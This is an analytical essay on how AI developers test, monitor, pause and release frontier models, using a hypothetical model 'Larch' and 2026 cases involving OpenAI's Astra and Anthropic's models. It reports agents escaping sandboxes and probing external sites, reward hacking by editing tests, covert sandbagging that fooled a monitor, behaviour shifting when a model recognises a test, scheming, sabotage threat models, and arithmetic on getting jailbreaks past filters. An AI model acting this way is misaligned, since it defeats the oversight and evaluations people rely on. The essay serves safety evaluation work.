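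A model's abilities may jump suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, cites research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The commentary argues that a dangerous change could therefore happen within a threefold increase or less, so it prefers OpenAI's doubling rule to the wider spacing that Anthropic used. One ability's history can't determine the right interval for another, but it does show that relying on a forecast of smooth progress is risky.

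Another problem with scheduling tests by the calendar is that progress may speed up. According to ABC News, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, models improve as much in a two-month gap between tests as they previously did in four months.

Outsiders can test snapshots too. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers had access to snapshots from different stages of training over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This gives testers more time than they would have just before a launch, but someone still has to repeat the important tests on the final version.

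### Watching the model at work

During reinforcement learning, Larch makes a huge number of attempts at its tasks, and each leaves a record of what it did and often of its written reasoning. Reviewers can find problems in these records that the scores don't show. For example, Larch may get full marks for repairing a program when it only changed the test that checks the program. This is called reward hacking, and because training strengthens whatever scores well, Larch will do more of it unless someone fixes the grader. 卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for using AI agents to find and repair training tasks with such flaws, and for tracking signs of evaluation awareness.

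Staff could not read all of these records, so companies use automated monitors. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. After its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has monitored all use of Astra with tools since 7 August.

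The system first uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

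If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. This is a sensible rule for a checkpoint that has to work at any hour, because nobody has to prove that something is wrong before stopping a run.

Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. If Larch used 10,000 hours of processor time to attempt its tasks, monitoring those attempts would take about 2,000 more. The share varies a lot between kinds of work.

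### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI built much of this while parts of its research were paused. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, after finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

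On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

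OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

These pauses were selective. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the more secure environments, which makes sense because stopping everything would also have stopped the research meant to fix the problem. But OpenAI both wrote the new requirements and decided when it had met them.

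The new arrangements were tested in practice on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached an external public chatbot service. Citing OpenAI's technical report, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) says that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than its earlier ones.

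The isolation failed only weeks after OpenAI had tightened it, but the monitoring caught the failure quickly, which is a good argument for having both. The human response is harder to judge. If the agent kept running for most of those two and a half hours, the reviewers took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August for highest-priority alerts.

On 25 September OpenAI also disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Hours later it announced its second pause in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause covered training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as inference with tools. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and that it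 expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

Since then, OpenAI has relied less on people to intervene first. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. According to 日本時事新聞, by November OpenAI was also stopping work automatically whenever its monitors detected that a model in training had reached the internet, and it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. People still have to find out what happened, but the model can now be stopped while they do.

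### Before staff and research systems get the model

Before a company lets staff use a model, the main question is what the model might do on its own initiative with the access they give it, and whether anyone would notice. Staff give the model much more access than customers do, but there are fewer of them and the company knows who they are. Before a release, much of the concern is whether a customer could get help with a weapon and whether the filters would stop it.

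Suppose Larch passes every test of its filters but tends to switch off any monitoring that slows it down. This would be a nuisance for most customers, but it could be a serious problem for the company's engineers, because Larch might switch off the monitoring of its own behavior.

A bad decision about internal use is easier to reverse in one respect, because the company can withdraw access the same day without affecting customers. But withdrawing access doesn't undo what the model has already done. If Larch has written part of the code that trains its successor, somebody has to check that code.

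Automated research makes this harder, because the model may do long stretches of work that no one reads. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) examines eight ways a model could commit sabotage. These include doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding flaws in code to help future models, poisoning the data that trains them, and keeping copies of itself running inside the company without permission. Six of the eight could begin before release. The other two clearly need outside users, because they involve sabotage within other AI developers or major governments.

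The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic deployed to its own staff before releasing it. Staff used the model widely for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. The case that this was acceptable has four parts:

- what Anthropic expected from its experience with earlier models and from the incentives in training
- an assessment of the model's alignment, which found no sign of consistent dangerous goals
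- evidence that the model could not have undermined that assessment, including tests of its ability to commit sabotage and to hide messages in its text, and a look at whether it recognised tests
- limits on how much the model could do on long tasks or work out without showing its reasoning

Only the first part would have been available before training. The third part is especially important for internal use, because a model that can fool its examiners makes the second part useless. Anthropic also relied on security controls and on monitoring the model's work inside the company. It concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

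That conclusion depends on how staff use the model. Anthropic considers catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if a model can't reliably do complex technical work and people review what it produces. It considers such sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, although the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Approval for one kind of use should therefore not carry over to another. For example, a committee that has cleared Larch to help engineers with code that they review should decide separately whether a thousand copies of Larch can run experiments overnight.

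A review can also miss problems because its tests are too short, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but over hours or days a model can take steps that each look acceptable and together produce a result its users would never have approved.

After pausing access, OpenAI looked for the cause and found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the new model to remember them better helped it stay within its limits for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user reviews it.

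Before giving staff access again, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the situations were few, OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong in them, and a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. The weeks that followed are better evidence, because the model was doing new work and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI does not say how long the pause or the review lasted, so other companies can't tell from this case how much time to set aside.

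### A waiting period before AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models.

The announcement and the training delay both appear in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and the government could block either step. The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is an experiment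 with this last idea.

Lifland expects the wait to slow AI progress more than the training delay does. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer.

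The 14-day wait is incomplete as a checkpoint because it sets when research use may begin but not what must be checked first. It adds safety only if Anthropic spends the time testing the model and is prepared to extend the wait when the results are bad. Two weeks is enough to run many short tests in parallel. It leaves less room to test a model that works on a single task for days or weeks, since reviewers may need to see how the model behaves late in such a task.

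## Capability tests before release

Just before release, Larch's developer can for the first time test something close to the finished model. The capability tests at this checkpoint assess what a capable user, or Larch itself, could do if the safeguards failed. The results determine how strong the safeguards need to be.

The developer can reach one of three conclusions about each capability threshold. "Below" means it has good reason to think Larch lacks the dangerous ability, and "above" means it has good evidence that Larch has it. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, the developer "cannot rule out" the ability, and a cautious developer protects the model as if it were above the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections although it had not established that the model needed them.

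### From a threat to a score

Capability testing starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what stops them today. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three cyber catastrophes the company wants to prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one, OpenAI considers whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

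In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices and its Critical threshold concerns experts. OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, so it tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. Experts would be designing something new, so for them it tests whether a model can predict how biological designs will perform.

Nobody can test these abilities by having a model help build a weapon, so testers choose safer tasks that need similar skills. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model predicts how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses enter cells using 35 mammals' versions of the protein the viruses attach to. Academic researchers had already done the experiments with imitation viruses that cannot reproduce, but had not published the results, so the model could not have memorised them. A low score offers little reassurance if the threat model is wrong and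 something other than a lack of the tested skills is stopping attackers.

Testers also need a baseline to compare a score with. For most of its High-level biology tests, OpenAI uses the score that only the top fifth of human experts reach. For the tacit-knowledge test, it uses the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
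|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra exceeds the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15. Its plain score is 60%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives 75%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions, which gives 60 out of 85, or about 71%. OpenAI's method is the most cautious, but its score can rise just because a model refuses more often. OpenAI believes this explains most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores.

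Testers can keep refusals from lowering a model's score by using a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse. OpenAI did this for its Critical-level biology tests. The helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.45 on the coronavirus test, slightly above the ordinary version's 0.42, and both were far below the threshold of 0.75. On a test about a human protein, the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one. OpenAI therefore ran both and used the better result.

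Experts then have to decide what the scores mean as a whole. Astra passed three of the four High-level thresholds, but OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it still treats Astra as High, and it accepts that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion. Astra reached none of the four Critical-level thresholds, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. OpenAI set those thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary.

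### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation. Larch may fail a task in a short chat but complete it with the same weights when given a debugger, a day of computing time and twenty copies of itself working in parallel.

The number of attempts matters too. If Larch has a 10% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on ten long attack scenarios. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives an average success rate of 59%, but Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The average is more relevant when an attacker gets only one chance before the victim notices, while the count of completed scenarios is more relevant if the attacker can keep trying.

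Good elicitation takes a lot of work and testers can't try everything, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. An attacker with a stolen model would have months to look for better elicitation methods, while a developer's testers may have only days.

### How OpenAI reached its finding on Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, a model has this capability if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

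OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the August conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. This evidence was enough to show that OpenAI could no longer make a good case that the model was below Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* correctly described the assessment as preliminary, since OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI tightened security without waiting for that classification.

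Later evidence included Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives V8's source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. The test checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that shows 8 of the 16 over five attempts gets 50% for that flaw, and one that runs its own code in any attempt gets full marks.

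Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, which showed that it could exploit known flaws very reliably. The score did not show that Astra could find unknown flaws, which the Critical definition requires. The test also covers only the JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser's defences.

OpenAI also worried about contamination, the risk that Astra had memorised answers from its training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the intended flaw, which dated from 2023. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to attack the engine successfully. This still took skill, but Astra could not have recalled a flaw that nobody had written about.

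OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its lead. While working on these tasks, it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack, which came closer to the Critical definition than anything in the original ExploitBench. The sample is narrow, however, because it covers only 20 flaws in one engine.

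In another automated test, Astra fully solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. The creators built these challenges from private programs, so contamination was unlikely. OpenAI also tested both models against 22 pieces of software similar to those that help contain its own models. Astra broke into 10 and Sol into 1, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. This result is especially relevant to what a model might do by itself, since it would need the same skill to leave its isolated environment.

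The most direct evidence came from long tests on a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, some common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They watched for danger and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

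These tests showed that Astra could find and exploit new flaws in real, protected software without expert guidance. They also showed that a time limit can change a test's result, because a browser test that ended after one day would have recorded a failure.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Its main test uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Astra found several zero-days, including one that gave it control of a widely used database system. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine in this test, the browser's sandbox was off.

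This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because the targets were different and OpenAI's experts gave Astra a lot of time and help from other agents. One confirmed attack on a protected system shows that the model has the ability, even if it fails against other systems, but doesn't show how widely that ability extends. The definition requires success against "many" systems without giving a number, so OpenAI's experts had to judge whether a browser, an operating system and the assorted zero-days were enough.

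On 1 September OpenAI concluded that they were, and it released Astra two days later. The August announcement had more effect on how OpenAI handled the model, because by September OpenAI had already spent more than three weeks strengthening the safeguards. Waiting for proof would have left two days for that work before the release.

### What a negative result supports

A model can fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because the testers did not bring the ability out, because the test was faulty, or because the model did not try. The developer can justifiably conclude that the model is below the capability threshold only if it can show that the other three explanations are unlikely.

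Even if Larch fails every task, the number of tasks limits what its developer can conclude. If the *n* tasks are independent, the highest true success rate *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. That rate is about 35% for 7 tasks, about 7% for 40, and 1% for roughly 300. So if Larch failed seven very hard challenges with one attempt at each, its developer could say that Larch is unreliable at them, but not that it is incapable of them. This conclusion also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of what an attacker would try.

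When a test task is easier than the real attack, a model's failure is stronger evidence that it can't carry out the attack, as the Carnegie piece points out. In OpenAI's protein test, for example, the model is given measurements for about half of the variants and has to predict the rest. Designing a dangerous protein from scratch is more open-ended.

A developer can also compare the new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model could help make known chemical or biological weapons but does not meet the company's threshold for new ones. This is partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

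This is efficient, and specific weaknesses are more informative than a total score. But any mistake in the earlier conclusion carries over to the new one, and Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold with some uncertainty. Also, if each of five models is slightly better than the one before, the fifth may be much better than the first, even though no single comparison showed a worrying difference. The developer can catch this gradual increase by repeating the full assessment from time to time.

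Tests can also become saturated, which means models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired two of the cyber tests it used for its High threshold for this reason. Near-perfect scores on an easy test can't show that a model is below a harder threshold, so a developer whose tests have all saturated has to build new ones or find other evidence. For AI research, Anthropic looks at its own pace of development. It placed Opus 5.5 below its threshold partly because its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a lasting doubling of that pace.

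Faulty tests can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test after staff read records of what the models did and noticed that some snapshots had worked out how many correct answers to expect from the name of a test environment setting, which included "single_true". That clue could have raised the snapshots' scores. OpenAI also dropped a test of research skills in which some problems turned out to be impossible, which would have made every model look weaker than it was.

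### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is hard to detect. A model might do this if it recognised a capability evaluation and had a reason to look harmless. It can't fake a working attack, so sandbagging only undermines conclusions that the model is "below" a capability threshold or that testers "cannot rule out" that it has reached one.

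OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag without getting caught. When testers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system read Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the testers also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. These results make Astra's low biology scores somewhat weaker evidence than the same scores from an older model. They do not show that Astra sandbagged in its real capability evaluations, because it was following instructions in these tests.

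Evaluation awareness is already a practical problem for behaviour evaluations. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) describes a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views, in which the model told the testers it thought they were testing it. A year later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. Because these rates were high and Apollo had only three days with the model, it considered Astra's low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment.

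Rates of evaluation awareness are lower when the test resembles real work. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and found signs of awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better results, though Astra may have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

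Anthropic therefore also examines what happens inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell how much to discount the audit's conclusions.

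One way to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is in one. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it covers only one environment. If the result holds more widely, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look considerably more honest than it is.

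Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and it sometimes interpreted the clues correctly. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results exaggerate the danger. But the institute notes that other developers' models have mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation and then overstepped their limits.

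### The version tested and the version released

Even a good test may cover an earlier version of the model than the one released, because outside testers need time and the developer often keeps training while they work. If Larch's testers receive a snapshot on 1 March and the developer releases the model on 29 March, the released model may have had four more weeks of training than the one they tested.

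Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI tested snapshots of its models that it later changed, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI had run its specialised misuse tests, which involve training a model further on dangerous material, only on older and weaker models. Its safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

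In reply, OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that the snapshots it tested were practically the same as the models it released. The first point is reasonable for automated tests, since a developer can run thousands of them in parallel, but less convincing for work that depends on people, such as finding a new way to elicit an ability. The second point may well have been true, but outsiders could not check it. Neither point addresses the criticism about older models, because a weak model's failure after extra training is little evidence of what a stronger one could do.

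In a case the following month, the version tested clearly mattered. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that snapshot, even to its own staff. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, explaining that the snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions and that later training had largely fixed the fault. Anthropic released a later version. Apollo had used extreme scenarios, and it thought many of the model's attempts would have failed in practice.

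Early access was useful because Anthropic got Apollo's warning before release and published it. But Apollo's findings did not apply directly to the released model, and a good result would not have either. The evidence that the released model behaved better came from Anthropic's own tests.

How much a version gap matters depends on what the developer changed and what the test measured. Two weeks of training in polite refusals probably won't improve Larch's hacking ability, although two weeks of training on difficult programming might. Behaviour can change faster than capabilities, as the Opus 4 case shows. The developer can repeat its automated tests on the final version with little effort and compare the scores. If the scores have barely changed, the results of the slower expert tests probably still apply.

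Recent system cards give more detail about versions. OpenAI's card for Astra and its announcement of 1 September identify several:

| Test | Version of Astra |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitBench results | With the wider cyber access that approved defenders get, not the default settings |
| OpenAI's Critical-level biology tests | The ordinary model and, in most of the tests, a helpful-only version |
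| SecureBio's biology tests | A pre-release snapshot, a helpful-only snapshot and two versions with safeguards |
| Apollo's deception tests | A "near-final, representative version", for three days |
| Gray Swan's tests with malicious instructions hidden in content | A snapshot with safeguards on |

Some of these differences are deliberate, because capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms, with more safeguards on Fable. A capability test of the underlying model applies to both forms, but each form needs its own safeguard tests.

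The term "near-final" is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not explain what changed between the version Apollo tested and the released one. Readers have to trust that the tested version was representative. The three-day testing period was also no longer than those that drew criticism in 2025, even though OpenAI considered this model far more dangerous.

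## Safeguard tests and the decision to release

Once tests show that Larch could do serious harm without safeguards, its developer has to decide whether the risk that remains with them is acceptable for the intended users. It may be acceptable for a bank's security team but not for an anonymous account opened an hour ago, even though both would use the same weights. The decision can also change without any change to Larch, for example if someone publishes a way to get past its filters.

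OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious users could get it to attack well-protected systems, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI guards against malicious users with refusals, filters, limits on access and investigations of suspicious accounts. To prevent unrequested actions, it trains Astra to respect restrictions and runs monitors that can stop the model's work.

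### Refusal tests

In a refusal test, the developer sends the model requests that it should refuse and counts the refusals. Good tests include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, such as by presenting a real attack as a classroom exercise. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's.

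This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each has a probability *q* of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With Astra's 8.5%, that chance is 59% after ten attempts and 95% after 34. With Sol's 41%, it reaches 95% after six.

Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, and an average refusal rate doesn't show how much their success rates differ. A refusal rate of 91.5% could mean that every jailbreak works 8.5% of the time, or that 8.5% of jailbreaks work every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can keep using it and share it with others.

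An attacker who gets past the refusals still has to get past the filters, keep the account open and carry out the attack. Suppose Larch has the same refusal rate as Astra, and a filter stops 95% of the harmful answers Larch gives. Each attempt then has about a 0.4% chance of success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 35% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, but only a 4% chance if the developer closes the account after ten attempts. Someone who can open ten accounts is back to 35%, so it matters how easily people can sign up again.

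Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the filter and the model fail independently. But a disguise that works on Larch may well work on the filter too. If the filter stops only half of the answers that get past the refusals, the chance of success in ten attempts rises from 4% to 35%. Developers therefore need to test the whole product as well as each safeguard separately.

### Filters and hired attackers

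The filters are usually classifiers, AI systems trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. For Astra, it made the safeguards better at taking several conversations into account, which helps against attackers who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces.

A filter test has to measure false alarms as well as missed attacks. Suppose Larch gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter stops 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the others. The filter would stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones each day. The developer can loosen the filter, accept complaints about blocked requests or exempt some trusted users.

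OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company also acknowledged the limits would prevent some organisations from fixing their own weaknesses.

Attackers invent new jailbreaks, so developers also pay people to look for them. OpenAI uses its own staff, outside specialists and automated attackers. After fixing a jailbreak, it repeats the attack in later tests to check that the fix still works. Passing these repeat tests shows only that the known jailbreaks are blocked, so the developer needs new attacks to find others. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it was still carrying out a new round of attacks on Astra but had already judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

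The number of jailbreaks found is a poor measure of the danger, because one may reveal a few lines of harmless code while another gets the model to comply with nearly every forbidden request. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks they report. As part of its plan for models that can automate AI research, it wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined. This target is useful because Anthropic can check whether the team meets it. If outsiders keep finding serious jailbreaks that its staff missed, the internal testing isn't good enough.

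Testers can also attack the system a company uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks doing this to part of Anthropic's system.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would respect restrictions by giving it office tasks in which an automated reviewer had just blocked one of its actions. Astra could stop or look for a safer method, but it would fail if it retried a similar command or exploited a badly configured system to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to bypass the review.

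As a second layer of protection, OpenAI monitors the released model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops those that seem unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards its public products had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But the models involved were running without those safeguards because they were in a capability test. Evidence that a safeguard protects customers doesn't apply to work the company does with the safeguard off.

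### Different access for different users

OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber functions:

| Users | Access to Astra |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | The general model, with refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Refusals of a wider range of cyber requests, and monitoring that takes more context into account |
| A small group of selected testers | Advanced cyber work from the start |
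| Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders | Advanced cyber work later, as OpenAI expands access |

Dividing users this way gives some defenders the functions they need without offering them to everyone. But if OpenAI lets approved defenders ask for working attacks, a high refusal rate on the general model doesn't protect against a defender who misuses that access or loses a password. For these users, the company needs good evidence about its identity checks, account security and records of use.

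### The argument for release

The developer then has to explain why all these results add up to an acceptable risk. For Larch, the argument could rest on four claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers can't get a working attack | Refusal tests, filter tests and red teaming | A jailbreak that works for most requests |
| Approved defenders won't misuse their wider access | Identity checks and records of use | A stolen account |
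| Outsiders can't obtain the weights | Tests of the company's security | A successful theft |
| Larch won't attack anything on its own initiative | Behaviour tests and tests of the monitors | Signs that Larch recognised the tests |

The developer needs good evidence for all four claims, since even excellent filters don't stop a thief who has the weights.

OpenAI presents its case for a model's safeguards in a Safeguards Report. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the report covers how the safeguards are designed and how the company verifies that they work. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decided that Astra met this standard, but the wording leaves a lot of room for judgment.

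Anthropic makes its argument in its Risk Reports. How strong the argument has to be depends on the attacker. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons, the argument should also cover well-funded teams with recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Red-team results that are enough for the first kind of model might therefore be far too weak for the second.

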